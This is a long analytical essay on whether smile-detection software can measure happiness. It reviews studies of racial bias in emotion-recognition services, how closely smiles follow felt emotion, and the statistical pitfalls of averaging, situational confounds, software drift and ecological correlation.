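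Face++ gave Black players higher anger scores even after Rhue accounted for how much they were smiling. Microsoft's software gave them higher contempt scores when their expressions were ambiguous, but this difference disappeared as their smiles widened. In The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Rhue compares two smiling players, Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white. Microsoft's software scored Collison 93 for happiness and Hayward 98. Face++ detected that both were smiling but gave Collison an anger score nearly as high as his happiness score.

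A gap of five points is as large as the imaginary app's rise from 0.31 in March to 0.36 in April. A constant bias would not affect comparisons between one person's own scores, but it could change which of two people or two neighbourhoods scores higher. Rhue's main results concern emotion scores, however, so they do not establish that either service gave Black players lower smile scores for equally broad smiles.

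Khan and Stinson ran a broader audit of two research models, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB. They ran the models on FairFace, a collection of faces that human annotators had labelled by apparent race, and examined 2,650 of the results. Among white faces that the models had labelled with a negative emotion, such as anger or sadness, 23.4% were smiling. The share was 33% for Black faces, 35.2% for Indian, 35.6% for East Asian and 37.7% for Southeast Asian faces. The shares for Latino and Middle Eastern faces did not differ from the share for white faces by a statistically significant amount.

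These percentages depend partly on how many people in each group are smiling, so they do not show how often the models misread a smile. Suppose that a model gives a negative label to 5% of smiling faces and 50% of unsmiling faces, whatever the person's race. In a group where 60 out of 100 people are smiling, it will give negative labels to 3 smiling and 20 unsmiling people, so smiling people will receive 13% of the negative labels. If 80 out of 100 are smiling, it will give negative labels to 4 smiling and 10 unsmiling people, and the share will rise to 29%, even though the model is equally likely to misread a smile in both groups.

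Khan and Stinson also found neutral faces among the negative labels more often for every non-white group than for white faces (51.2% for Black faces, 32.7% for white faces). This makes bias more plausible, but the same objection applies. A clearer test would compare the scores of faces that human coders had rated as smiling equally strongly.

Google's test results are more reassuring, because the accuracy of Poh and colleagues' network hardly varied with sex, skin tone or age. But equal accuracy does not guarantee equal average scores. Suppose two groups of 100 people each include 50 who are smiling, and a detector makes ten mistakes in each group. If it misses ten smiles in the first group and raises ten false alarms in the second, it will count 40 smilers in the first and 60 in the second. The detector is 90% accurate for both groups, but a smile index based on its labels would place the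 second far above the first.

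## How closely smiles follow felt happiness

Even a perfect smile detector would be a poor guide to happiness if people often smiled without feeling happy, or felt happy without smiling. Psychologists call the degree to which a feeling and its expression occur together "coherence". Since the 1920s they have measured it in the laboratory by provoking an emotion, asking people how they feel and recording their faces.

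### Three ways to measure coherence

*Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) reviewed these experiments using three statistics. One is the correlation across people, which measures whether those who rated themselves more amused overall by the same film also smiled more.

Researchers can also measure the share of people who show the expression, for example the percentage of amused listeners who smile at a joke. Barrett and colleagues call this reliability.

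The correlation within one person compares that person's smiles and ratings across many moments. A participant rates 30 jokes, or gives a running rating during a film, and the researchers check whether that person smiled more at the moments they rated funnier. The researchers repeat the calculation for each participant and average the results.

The correlation within a person can differ greatly from the correlation between people. Suppose Maya and Tom hear the same three jokes, and both rate them 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. On a ten-point scale of smile intensity, Maya's smiles score 1, 2 and 3, and Tom's score 6, 7 and 8. Within each person the correlation is 1. But Tom's smiles average 7 and Maya's average 2, so anyone who compared only their smiles would wrongly conclude that Tom was far more amused.

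Reisenzein and colleagues consider the correlation within a person the most informative of the three for a single emotion, and the correlation between people the least. Which one matters for a smile index depends on how the index is used. The imaginary phone app compares its owner's smiles in March and April, so it works only if that person's smiles follow their feelings. A ranking of employees or cities works only if people who smile more are also happier.

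### Amusement and quieter pleasures

Basic emotion theory treats amusement as a kind of happiness. Reisenzein and colleagues separated amusement from other pleasant feelings, mainly joy and sensory pleasure, and found a large difference between the two.

| Statistic | Amusement | Other pleasant feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between people | 0.32 to 0.57 | 0.09 to 0.60 |
| Share of people who smiled | 57% to 100% | no figures |
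| Average correlation within a person | 0.56 to 0.73 | 0.04 to 0.36 |

On average, a joke made 57% of listeners smile, and tickling made 61% of people smile. An unexpected funny event made 90% smile or laugh, and a clowning experimenter got a Duchenne smile from every participant. The highest correlation in the right-hand column, 0.60, probably also reflects amusement, because the films in those studies were partly funny.

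The correlations within a person for other pleasant feelings come from only three studies. In one, people rated how pleasant photographs were while electrodes recorded the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth. The average correlation was 0.36 for women and 0.04 for men. Another study found correlations of about 0.30 for pictures, 0.20 for sounds and 0.10 for words. In the third, people imagined happy scenes, and the correlation was 0.19.

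Two studies of amusement also used electrodes and found correlations of 0.63 and 0.56, so electrodes don't explain the low figures. A better explanation is that a photograph of a pleasant scene produces a weaker feeling than a good joke, and a weak feeling may not move the face. Reisenzein and colleagues doubt this because even moderate amusement goes with smiling. But the experiments that directly tested whether expressions match feelings more closely when the feelings are stronger covered only surprise, sadness and amusement, so intense joy might still be more visible than the mild pleasure of looking at photographs.

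Display rules don't explain the gap well either. People smile more at funny things when a friend is present, even if they are no more amused, and coherence for most other emotions is low even when people are alone. Reisenzein and colleagues suggest that amusement may be special because humour is social by nature. Someone laughing alone at a comedian is, in a sense, responding to another person, which would fit Fridlund's view that solitary smiles often have an imagined audience.

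These findings suggest that smile detection is poorly suited to measuring quiet contentment. A woman may feel better gardening than she does at a comedy club, but she will probably smile much less. If she replaces comedy nights with gardening, her smile index could fall even though her mood has improved.

*Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* reports that people in different countries mostly defined happiness, at the psychological level, as inner harmony, which a smile index may barely detect. They also named harmonious relationships with family and others, which the index might capture better because people smile more in company.

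The same findings support the design of the meditation-app trial, in which software measured participants' smiles during a funny video, because amusement is the pleasant feeling that faces show most reliably. Google's phone clips showed people doing whatever they happened to be doing, so much of the pleasure in them was probably of kinds that show less on the face.

### The dispute over a correlation of 0.30

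Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined the results of many studies of Ekman's six emotions in three meta-analyses. When they counted only full expressions coded with FACS, the average co-occurrence of an emotion and its predicted expression was 0.13, where 1 would mean they always occurred together. The average rose to 0.23 when they included partial expressions and other coding systems. The average correlation between the intensity of an emotion and that of its expression was 0.30.

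These averages cover six emotions, so they are not estimates for happiness alone. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, with happiness in between. An earlier meta-analysis by the same two researchers and Reisenzein suggests that happiness raises the average. *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) reports that that meta-analysis's overall correlation dropped when studies of happiness and amusement were left out. For happiness without amusement, the ranges in the 2013 review are a better guide than these averages.

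Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They pointed out that the association between emotions and predicted expressions was up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology. It was also stronger than 76% of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology.

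They also objected that the main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement and studies that followed the same person over time. These studies have the highest coherence, so including them would have raised the figures. Durán and Fernández-Dols held to their conclusion in a reply titled *Basic emotions do not reliably co-occur with predicted facial expressions*.

Both sides can be right about the numbers because they judge them by different standards. If emotions had nothing to do with faces, the correlation would be close to zero, so a correlation of 0.30 supports a theory that links them, and it is a respectable result for the field. But reading one person's happiness from one smile requires a much closer link. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for. At 0.30, a straight-line relationship with smile strength accounts for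 9% of the variation in happiness and leaves 91% unexplained.

The table shows what different correlations would mean in practice. It assumes that happiness and smiling both follow bell curves, and that happiness has a standard deviation of 20 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Someone who guessed the average for everyone would then have a typical error of 20 points.

| Correlation | Variation accounted for | Typical error when using the smile | Chance that the bigger smiler of two people is happier |
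|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 19.9 points | 53% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 19.1 points | 60% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 17.3 points | 67% |
| 0.70 | 49% | 14.3 points | 75% |

When smiles and felt happiness correlate at 0.30, seeing a person's smile reduces the typical error in estimating their happiness by less than one point. Guessing that the happier of two people is the one who smiles more would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even at a correlation of 0.70, about the highest found for amusement, one in four of these guesses would be wrong.

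The argument about whether to include amusement also matters in practice for a smile index, because how well the index tracks a person's mood depends on how much of their happy time they spend amused. It might work fairly well for a student who spends every evening joking with flatmates, but hardly at all for someone who prefers to read alone.

### Software compared with self-report

In most of these studies, people or electrodes measured the smiles. Tcherkassof and Dupré tested commercial software on unposed facial expressions. They used recordings of people who believed they were taking part in a study of an "ergonomic visual task". Each person sat alone, watched videos or used a computer, and then rated how strongly they had felt various emotions. Hidden cameras filmed the participants' faces, and they agreed afterwards to let researchers use the recordings.

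The researchers ran AFFDEX, an emotion recognition program, on 232 of the videos, and 1,383 students labelled the emotions they saw in them. Across the six basic emotions, the software's labels correlated with people's own reports at 0.12, and the students' labels at 0.24.

The software and the students both did better on happiness than on most other emotions. People reported happiness as their strongest emotion in 72 of the videos, and the software labelled 32 of those (44%) as happy. It also labelled as happy 20 of the 73 videos in which people reported mainly some other emotion, so its "happy" labels were correct 62% of the time. That is not much better than chance, since about half of all these videos were happy ones. The students did slightly better, recognising 35 of the 72, and their "happy" labels were correct 69% of the time.

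The test may understate the software's accuracy. In 12 of the 20 mistaken cases, people reported mainly surprise, which can be pleasant. The researchers also gave each video a single label, although some lasted more than 20 minutes, so a short burst of laughter could be lost among other expressions. But they left out people whose strongest emotions were tied, and mixed feelings are probably harder to read from a face.

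Newer studies disagree widely. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) showed 148 Korean adults short clips chosen to evoke joy, anxiety, sadness or no strong emotion. The participants watched alone, and software scored their faces. Its joy score had a correlation of 0.43 with the joy they reported. The clips came from comedy shows, news broadcasts and YouTube, so much of that joy was probably amusement.

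Participants' smiles varied far more than their joy ratings. During the joyful clips, the middle half of participants gave joy ratings less than three points apart on a ten-point scale, but their smile scores varied roughly tenfold. Women smiled more strongly than men but reported similar joy. This is another reason to doubt Wu and colleagues' conclusion, based on Instagram smile scores, that women are happier than men.

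Some differences came from software errors rather than expressions. Choi and colleagues excluded seven people with abnormally high scores after checking the recordings by hand and finding that the software had mistaken features such as makeup, large eyes or the natural shape of the lips for facial movements. Such checks would be much harder for a company with millions of users.

FaceReader's agreement with self-reported feelings varies widely. In *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, FaceReader's happiness score correlated with self-reported happiness at 0.87 in one group. For valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, the correlation was also 0.87 in that group but only 0.46 in the other. The 0.46 estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.69.

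*Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* describes an experiment in which different people received different treatments, such as pleasant images with happy music. FaceReader's valence scores did not differ between the treatments and did not correlate with how people said they felt. Earlier studies that found an effect on the scores had exposed the same people to different conditions. Differences in people's usual expressions can hide a link between expression and feeling within each person, as in the example of Maya and Tom.

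Shen, Dillard and Peng (2022) also compared FaceReader with self-report in *Correspondence between Two Methods of Measuring Discrete Emotions*. Each of 113 students watched the same seven videos, which allowed the researchers to account for differences between individuals. They reported "initial evidence" that the two methods correspond.

Averaging over viewers can also produce high correlations, as Cowen and colleagues found with their webcam recordings. *Automatic facial coding predicts self-report of emotion, advertisement and brand effects* averaged people's reactions to each video commercial. Commercials that produced more AU6 and AU12 had much higher ratings for joy, but also for surprise. Such averages can help an advertiser learn which commercial people enjoy, but they do not show which viewers were happy, and here they could not separate joy from surprise.

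### Playing against a friend or a stranger

Hess and colleagues had earlier questioned Fridlund's failure to find a link between happiness and smiling. Everyone in his experiment watched the same video, so their happiness may have varied too little for a link to appear. When Hess and colleagues used films that differed in how funny they were, smiling depended on both the film and the viewers' company.

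Gratch, Cheng and colleagues (2013), in *Felt emotion and social context determine the intensity of smiles*, extended this work with a smile detector and a rigged game. They recruited 136 people in Los Angeles, who played in pairs, some with a friend and others with a stranger, and could see each other by live video. Players took turns to spin a roulette wheel, and clicked a mouse as fast as they could to enlarge their own colour's share of it. The players thought the wheel was fair, but the researchers had decided in advance who would win so that they could control how happy the players felt.

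Players rated their joy from 0 to 100 before the game, twice during it and at the end. Software scored their smiles from 0 to 100 in the two seconds after the wheel stopped. To check the software, the researchers asked people to rate how pleasant the expressions in 579 clips looked. These ratings correlated with the software's scores at 0.71.

Winning made people happier than losing, and friends and strangers reported nearly the same joy. Their smiles were very different.

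| Position in the game | Average smile with a friend | Average smile with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 66 | 33 |
| Ahead | 43 | 16 |
| Even | 41 | 20 |
| Behind | 30 | 29 |
| Lost | 36 | 23 |

Smiles were a reasonable guide to how the game was going among friends, but not among strangers. People who had just lost to a friend smiled slightly more on average than people who had just beaten a stranger. A smile index would have ranked those losers above those winners, although winners felt more joy.

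Strangers who won smiled less than friends who won, which counts against the idea that smiles merely display joy. But joy does seem connected with smiling, since friends smiled much more when they won than when they lost. Fridlund could reply that a winner has more reason to tease a friend than a loser does. The researchers didn't ask about social emotions such as pride, which may have been stronger among friends. Nobody played alone, so the experiment can't show how well smiles follow joy without company.

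Gratch and colleagues saw hints that strangers were hiding their reactions. One woman, for example, pressed her lips together after an unlucky spin and then quickly smiled. But the researchers had not yet analysed such cases systematically, and strangers may instead have had less reason to share their delight.

A man who moves to a new city and spends his days among strangers may smile less even if he is just as happy as before, so a smile index could wrongly show a drop in his happiness. Software could correct for this only if it had data on who he was with.

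### Errors in self-report

All of these studies use people's own reports as the standard because there is no better one. When a face and a report disagree, researchers usually count the face as wrong, but the report may be wrong instead. Tcherkassof and Dupré point out that people reconstruct their feelings from memory, notice only some parts of an experience, and may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Someone who has just seen cheerful pictures while listening to cheerful music can easily guess the expected answer.

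Rating scales also add errors. In Tcherkassof and Dupré's study, 35% of the 358 people originally recorded had no single strongest emotion, partly because a scale from 0 to 5 leaves little room to distinguish two strong feelings. People also use scales differently, so two people who feel equally happy may give different ratings. This weakens correlations between people but matters less when researchers compare ratings from the same person.

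Random errors in either measure make a correlation look weaker than it really is. Statisticians express this with reliability, a number from 0 to 1 for how free a measure is of random error:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of reports × reliability of smile scores)

If the reports have a reliability of 0.7 and the smile scores 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.30 implies a true correlation of about 0.40. For the true correlation to be 0.90, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.33, so two-thirds of the variation in each measure would be noise. This is hard to believe because ratings of amusement correlate with smiling at around 0.7 in similar experiments.

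Quieter feelings may be harder to report than amusement, however. *The experience and meta awareness of pleasure* discusses flow, a state of complete absorption in an activity. A climber in the middle of a difficult route may not notice that she is enjoying herself. According to Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, a psychologist who studied flow, "Being happy would be a distraction", yet people afterwards describe the experience as extremely positive. Asking her how she feels during the climb would interrupt it, and a later report would depend on memory.

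A smile index doesn't solve this problem, since someone absorbed in a difficult task is unlikely to be smiling.

People can also misjudge their own facial expressions. Tcherkassof and Dupré describe experiments in which participants left a laboratory and unexpectedly found themselves in a strange room with green walls and a red chair. Only 5% showed the full expected expression of surprise, but participants overestimated how much surprise their faces had shown. If people make the same mistake about happiness, they will overestimate how reliably smiles indicate feelings.

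### When smiles and feelings don't match

Mauss, Shallcross and colleagues (2011), in *Don't hide your happiness!*, treated a mismatch between smile and feeling as a characteristic of the person that might affect their later wellbeing, whereas the studies discussed so far treat it as measurement error. They argued that a smile helps people form close relationships when it accurately signals how the smiler feels, and that an unfelt smile may make this harder.

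The researchers first measured participants' depressive symptoms and wellbeing. Six months later, in a laboratory, they measured how closely each person's positive behaviour followed their positive feelings from moment to moment. After another six months, they measured symptoms and wellbeing again, along with social connectedness.

People whose behaviour and feelings matched less well in the laboratory had more depressive symptoms and lower wellbeing six months later. This held after the researchers adjusted for initial symptoms and wellbeing, and for how much positive emotion each person had felt and shown in the laboratory. Differences in social connectedness statistically accounted for the link, as the researchers had predicted.

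The study cannot establish that mismatched smiles cause depression. The researchers first measured symptoms six months before the laboratory session, so some participants may have become depressed in between. That depression could have both disrupted their expressions and led to their later symptoms.

Even without a causal link, the result is a problem for smile indexes. Two students might watch the same comedy, enjoy it equally and smile for the same number of minutes, but one smiles at the jokes she finds funny, while the other smiles politely through the dull parts and keeps a straight face at the jokes she likes. On these findings, the second student is likely to report lower wellbeing six months later, but a smile index would give them both the same score. To tell them apart, the software would need moment-by-moment reports from the students of how they felt.

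## Whether averaging over time produces a wellbeing measure

People who build smile indexes want to know whether April was a better month than March, rather than how a phone's owner felt at a particular moment. Even if a single smile is weak evidence of how someone feels, an average over hundreds of photographs might be enough for that comparison if the errors cancel out.

### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

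Imagine that the phone app scores each photograph from 0 to 100, and that every score is the sum of four parts:

score = baseline + (sensitivity × feeling) + situation + random error

The baseline depends on the person, for example on their resting mouth shape and how readily they smile. Sensitivity is how many points their score rises when their feeling improves by one point. The situation term covers other influences that push the score in a predictable direction, such as company, bright sunlight or a request to say cheese. Random error is whatever is left, such as a blink or a mouth caught mid-word.

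When the app averages many photographs, only the random error shrinks. The baseline and the sensitivity don't change, and the average effect of the situations remains. If the random error is typically 20 points for one photograph, the standard error (the typical random error of the average) for 400 photographs is 20 ÷ √400, or 1 point.

Averaging over time can turn a very poor measure into a good one. If a woman's average mood has a standard deviation of 5 points from month to month, and her smile score changes by 0.5 points for each point of mood, her mood moves her average score by about 2.5 points. A single photograph from each month would correlate with her monthly mood at only 0.12, because the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of 20 points. An average of 400 photographs a month would correlate with it at 0.93. Low correlations between single smiles and feelings therefore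 do not by themselves refute a smile index.

Averaging over more photographs reduces random error, but it does not remove the effect of a lasting change in a person's situation. Suppose an app averages the smile scores of a woman's photographs into a smile index, and her photographs score 30 points higher when she is in company. She then joins a choir, which raises the share of photographs taken in company from 30% to 50%. Company now contributes 15 points to her average instead of 9, so her index rises by 6 points even if she feels exactly as she did before. If the standard error is 1 point, the app would report a clear improvement. Ten times as many photographs would cut the standard error to about 0.3 points but would not change the 6-point rise.

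Smaller changes in situation also limit the index's accuracy. If they typically move her monthly average by 3 points regardless of her mood, the correlation falls from 0.93 to 0.62, and even an unlimited number of photographs would raise it only to 0.64.

Singh, Atrey and Hegde, in *Do Individuals Smile More in Diverse Social Company?*, used Face++ to score smiles in thousands of photographs that New Yorkers had posted on Instagram and Twitter. Photographs of several people averaged 52.8 on Instagram and 53.7 on Twitter, compared with 33.8 and 33.1 for photographs of one person. With a gap of about 20 points, the choir would add 4 points to the woman's index instead of 6. The effect might be even smaller in candid pictures of the same person over time, since the study compared photographs of different people and many of the groups were probably posing.

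A defender of smile indexes can reply that company makes people happier, so the index ought to rise. There is good evidence that company has this effect. In *Weekends and Subjective Well-Being*, Helliwell and Wang (2011) analysed answers from 527,281 Americans in the Gallup-Healthways poll, which Google later used as its benchmark. People spent 7.1 hours a day socially with friends or family at weekends and 5.4 hours on weekdays, and the researchers estimate that the extra time raises average happiness by about 2%. Part of the choir's effect on the index could therefore reflect a real gain in happiness. If singing made the woman feel 2 points better, her improved mood would add 1 point to her index and the company would add 6. The index would rise by 7 points, and the photographs would not show how much each contributed.

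Even random error shrinks more slowly with averaging when photographs come in bursts. Poh and colleagues collected about 231 clips per person per day from about 39 phone unlocks, or roughly six clips per unlock. A participant who was chewing in one clip was probably still chewing in the next. If 400 photographs come in 40 bursts of ten, and the random errors within each burst correlate at 0.5, the standard error is 2.3 points, compared with 1 point if the errors were independent.

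### Moments the camera misses

At eight seconds each, 231 clips add up to about 31 minutes a day. Poh and colleagues' participants slept for 6.6 hours a night on average, so the clips covered about 3% of their waking time. That would be plenty for a random sample, but the software recorded only people who had just unlocked a phone and were facing it, and the researchers used only frames in which the mouth was visible and the picture was neither blurred nor too dark. The data would hardly include someone lying in a dark bedroom with a fever, or someone who had left the phone in a drawer to play with their children.

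The participants then deleted some of the clips. The share they kept varied by about 23 percentage points across the middle half of participants. If a participant deletes 16 of every 100 clips because a friend is in the picture, and those clips would have scored 20 points higher than the rest, her average will be 3.2 points too low, however many weeks she records.

If someone deletes the same kinds of clips every month, the deletions don't affect a comparison between March and April, because they lower both averages by the same amount. The comparison fails if the person's deletion habits change. For example, a man who falls in love in April and deletes every clip that includes his new girlfriend could have his lowest smile index that month, even if he was happier than in any other month.

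Poh and colleagues point out that a finished product would not need the manual review they used as a safeguard in their study, because the phone could score faces as it recorded them. This would solve the problem of deleted clips, but the phone would still miss moments people spend away from it.

Social media users are more selective, since they post only a few of the pictures they take. Even among the images Singh and colleagues collected, fewer than a quarter contained a face the software could find. The researchers also excluded users who seemed to be tourists, on the assumption that travellers smile more in photographs.

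### Changes in software, faces and customs

A smile index that runs for years also needs a detector that stays the same. In March 2019, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Launches Enhanced Face Analysis* (2019) announced the fifth model update since the service began, and AWS's *Amazon Rekognition improves Face Analysis* (2019) announced another five months later. Both times the new model became the default for customers, so an app's detector could change without its developers doing anything. Amazon did not say whether either update changed the smile scores.

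A software update can shift the average by detecting faces that the old version missed, even if every old photograph keeps its score. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition announces updates to its face detection, analysis, and recognition capabilities* (2018), one new version detected 40% more faces in some of the most difficult images, such as those with deep shadows or with hats or hands in the way. Suppose the phone app has been finding 300 faces a month with an average score of 30. If an update lets it find 40 more, all at dimly lit parties and with an average score of 80, the monthly average will rise to about 36.

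*HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) measured this kind of drift by sending the same inputs to commercial AI services between 2020 and 2022. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset. Confidence scores could change even when the labels did not. On recordings of spoken digits, the confidence of Microsoft's speech software rose by about 32% between 2020 and 2021, although its accuracy fell slightly.

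Chen and colleagues found that the three facial emotion services they tested, from Google, Microsoft and Face++, hardly changed. On one collection of faces, Microsoft's software gave different labels to about 3% of the images, with almost no effect on accuracy. If a smile detector changed its label from "not smiling" to "smiling" on 3% of images, an index that counted smiles would rise by 3 points, but in practice some changes would probably go the other way. Drift is therefore a smaller worry for face analysis than for speech software, although they did not test Amazon's face analysis.

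A company can also withdraw a detector. Microsoft gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using its smile attribute, so anyone who had built an index on it had to switch to other software or stop. The best protection is to keep the photographs and rescore them all with one version. However, the product that Poh and colleagues have in mind would not store video permanently, which is good for privacy but makes rescoring impossible. Its developers would have to run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks and correct for the difference.

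A smile index can also change when a person's face or camera changes. Parkinson's disease can make a face less expressive, dental work can make a self-conscious person smile more, and a new phone may have a sharper lens. These changes last for months or years, so they would look like lasting changes in mood.

Over decades, people also change their ideas about when to smile. For *A Century of Portraits* (2015), Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues collected 37,921 yearbook portraits from 115 American high schools, dating from 1905 to 2013. They measured how far the corners of each student's mouth turned up, and checked on recordings of six other people that this measure rose with the strength of AU12. The average smile grew rapidly from the 1900s to the 1950s, shrank somewhat in the 1960s and then grew again.

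The growth in smiling probably has more to do with photography than with happiness. Ginosar and colleagues draw on Kotchemidova, who found that people in the late nineteenth century posed for photographs as they would for a painter, with a serious expression they could hold for a long time. Etiquette favoured a small mouth, and photographers told sitters to say "prunes". In the twentieth century, Kodak's advertisements taught customers to smile for snapshots, because the company wanted people to associate photography with holidays and other happy occasions. By the Second World War, even soldiers leaving for the front smiled in their portraits.

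A smile index based on the yearbooks would suggest that American teenagers became much happier during two world wars and the Depression. The same change in custom may explain the apparent link between smiling and long life among baseball players, which disappeared once researchers accounted for birth year. The mix of students in the yearbooks also changed, since fewer than 10% of American 18-year-olds finished high school in the early 1900s and almost half did by the end of the 1960s. Changes in custom matter a great deal when tracking a country's happiness over a generation, but less when comparing March with April or when using candid clips instead of posed portraits.

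### Why agreement between averages is not enough

Google's correlation of 0.92 between smiling and reported happiness is based on only seven data points, one for each day of the week, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.99. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the seven days as independent. Helliwell and Wang found that happiness was roughly the same from Monday to Friday and higher on Saturday and Sunday, so the seven days provide essentially two levels of happiness to compare with smiling.

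If happiness rises at weekends, almost anything else that rises at weekends will correlate with it. A café might sell 20, 30, 20, 20 and 30 pancakes from Monday to Friday, 90 on Saturday and 100 on Sunday. If happiness has one level on weekdays and a higher one at weekends, its correlation with pancake sales is 0.99.

Time spent with other people may help explain why reports of happiness and smiling rise at weekends. Helliwell and Wang (2015), in *How Was the Weekend?*, studied working Americans in the same poll. The share who said they had felt happy for much of the previous day was 89.3% on weekdays and 92.2% at weekends, and the share who had smiled or laughed a lot rose from 83.7% to 87.1%. Among full-time workers who described their workplace as trusting, happiness rose by 2.5 percentage points at weekends, but this rise vanished once the researchers accounted for time spent with friends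 and family. Some of the rise remained for workers in less trusting workplaces.

Google's weekly pattern would therefore look much the same if people smiled more when they were with others and smiling had no other connection with mood. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to look at times when people are unhappy with others or happy alone, such as a tense family lunch or a contented afternoon in the garden.

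A correlation across groups can also differ greatly from the correlation across the individuals in them. Robinson showed this in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* with data from the 1930 US census. The percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate correlated at 0.946 across nine regions, but being Black and being illiterate correlated at only 0.203 across individuals.

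In Robinson's other example, the correlation even changed sign. Immigrants were somewhat more likely than other Americans to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.118), but regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy (−0.619), because immigrants lived mostly where literacy was high. Similarly, cities where people post more smiling photographs could be happier on average even if the people who post them are no happier than their neighbours.

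Researchers who measure happiness from words have already faced this problem. For *Temporal Patterns of Happiness and Information in a Global Social Network* (2011), Dodds, Harris and colleagues asked people to rate more than 10,000 words from 1 to 9 by how each one made them feel. They then averaged the ratings of the words in billions of tweets to chart daily and weekly cycles of happiness.

In *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020) compared 1,208 American counties using these word ratings, a measure built to track a population's mood over time. The scores correlated with life satisfaction at −0.27, so counties with happier words were, if anything, less satisfied. This was partly because words that word lists treat as positive, such as "lol" and "love", were more common in unhappier counties.

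Jaidka and colleagues also trained a model directly on survey answers, and its estimates correlated with counties' life satisfaction at 0.62. In a smaller set of counties, models trained on tweets from 2012 and 2013 were only slightly less accurate for 2015 and 2016. A smile index for counties might also improve if someone trained it on survey answers. But in a sample of 2,321 Facebook users, the correlations between language scores and individuals' own answers were all below 0.25, so a measure that works for counties may still measure individuals' wellbeing poorly.

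Comparing different people also cannot replace comparing one person's good and bad days. *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* notes that people who respond faster in tests are often more accurate, but the same person becomes less accurate when hurrying. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes research in which more fearful people avoided more situations, while a few individuals were more likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid. Similarly, people who smile a lot might be happier on average, but a man who jokes whenever he is anxious would smile most in his worst months.

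### Tracking one person and ranking many

Centring, the subtraction of each person's average that Google used for its weekly pattern, removes one of the lasting errors completely:

centred score = sensitivity × (feeling − usual feeling) + (situation − usual situation) + random error

The baseline has gone, which makes centring a sensible choice for studying how smiles change during the week.

Centring also makes it impossible to rank people by their average scores, because everyone's centred scores average zero over the whole period, however much they smiled. If the phone app centred each month separately, March and April would both average zero, and the averages would never show its owner a change. To show one, the app would have to compare both months with a fixed period, such as the first month of use.

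Centring scores on each person's own average does not remove differences in how strongly people's faces respond to mood. A rise of 5 points could mean a large improvement in mood for someone with an impassive face and a small one for someone with a very expressive face.

Without centring, a ranking would mostly reflect differences in people's baselines. In Poh and colleagues' regression, the standard deviation of those baselines was about twelve times the effect of a weekend.

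Comparisons between women and men show that baselines can be misleading. In Google's regression, the gap between women and men was nearly four times the weekend effect. Ginosar and colleagues found that girls smiled more than boys in yearbooks throughout the century. Singh and colleagues found lower smile scores in photographs with more men, and cite a meta-analysis of 162 research reports in which women smiled more often.

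Helliwell and Wang found that women reported being slightly happier than men on weekdays and slightly less happy at weekends. Women were happier overall only because a week has more weekdays. A persistent gap in smiling between women and men therefore does not track the difference in reported happiness, which reverses at weekends. Different expectations about when women and men should smile are a more likely cause of the smiling gap.

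Comparing countries raises the same problem on a larger scale, because both baselines and sensitivities may differ. Cowen and colleagues rescaled the scores within each country to allow for milder expressions in Japan. This corrects for differences in intensity, but it also removes the differences in national averages that a ranking is supposed to measure.

Researchers could adjust the national scores by measuring how much smiles differ between people in different countries who report the same feelings in the same situations. This would depend on self-reports and on the assumption that people in these countries use the rating scale in the same way.

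### What a perfect average of feelings would leave out

Even if a smile index gave the exact average of how a person felt over a year, whether it measured wellbeing would depend on what wellbeing is. According to Helliwell and Wang, followers of Epicurus or Jeremy Bentham, who hold that a good life has more pleasure than pain, would regard a sum of momentary feelings as the best measure. Aristotle thought that pleasure was only part of a good life, and Helliwell and Wang credit him with the idea of asking people to assess their lives as a whole.

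People's ratings of their lives can change much less than their reports of feelings. The Gallup-Healthways poll asked people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Working Americans' average was 6.92 on weekdays and 6.94 at weekends, a rise of about 0.2%, while reported enjoyment rose by 6.8% and stress fell by 32.5%.

A long-term average of feelings might still capture life satisfaction, since averaging over a year would smooth out differences between weekends and weekdays. Helliwell and Wang's more important point is that judgements of life depend much more on social and economic circumstances than emotions do. A man who loses his job in May might spend a pleasant summer with his friends and still rate his life two steps lower on the ladder.

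Meaning is even harder to infer from an average of feelings. A hospice volunteer may come home sad most evenings and still consider the work the most worthwhile thing she has ever done. If only her feelings counted towards her wellbeing, she would be better off doing something more enjoyable.

A smile index would also miss much of what a true average of feelings includes, because smiles mainly reflect pleasant feelings. Among working Americans, the share who had felt happy for much of the day was 3 percentage points higher at weekends, while the share who had felt stressed was 15 points lower, at 31% instead of 46%. A smile detector might register little of that drop in stress, because it gives similarly low scores to calm and worried faces.

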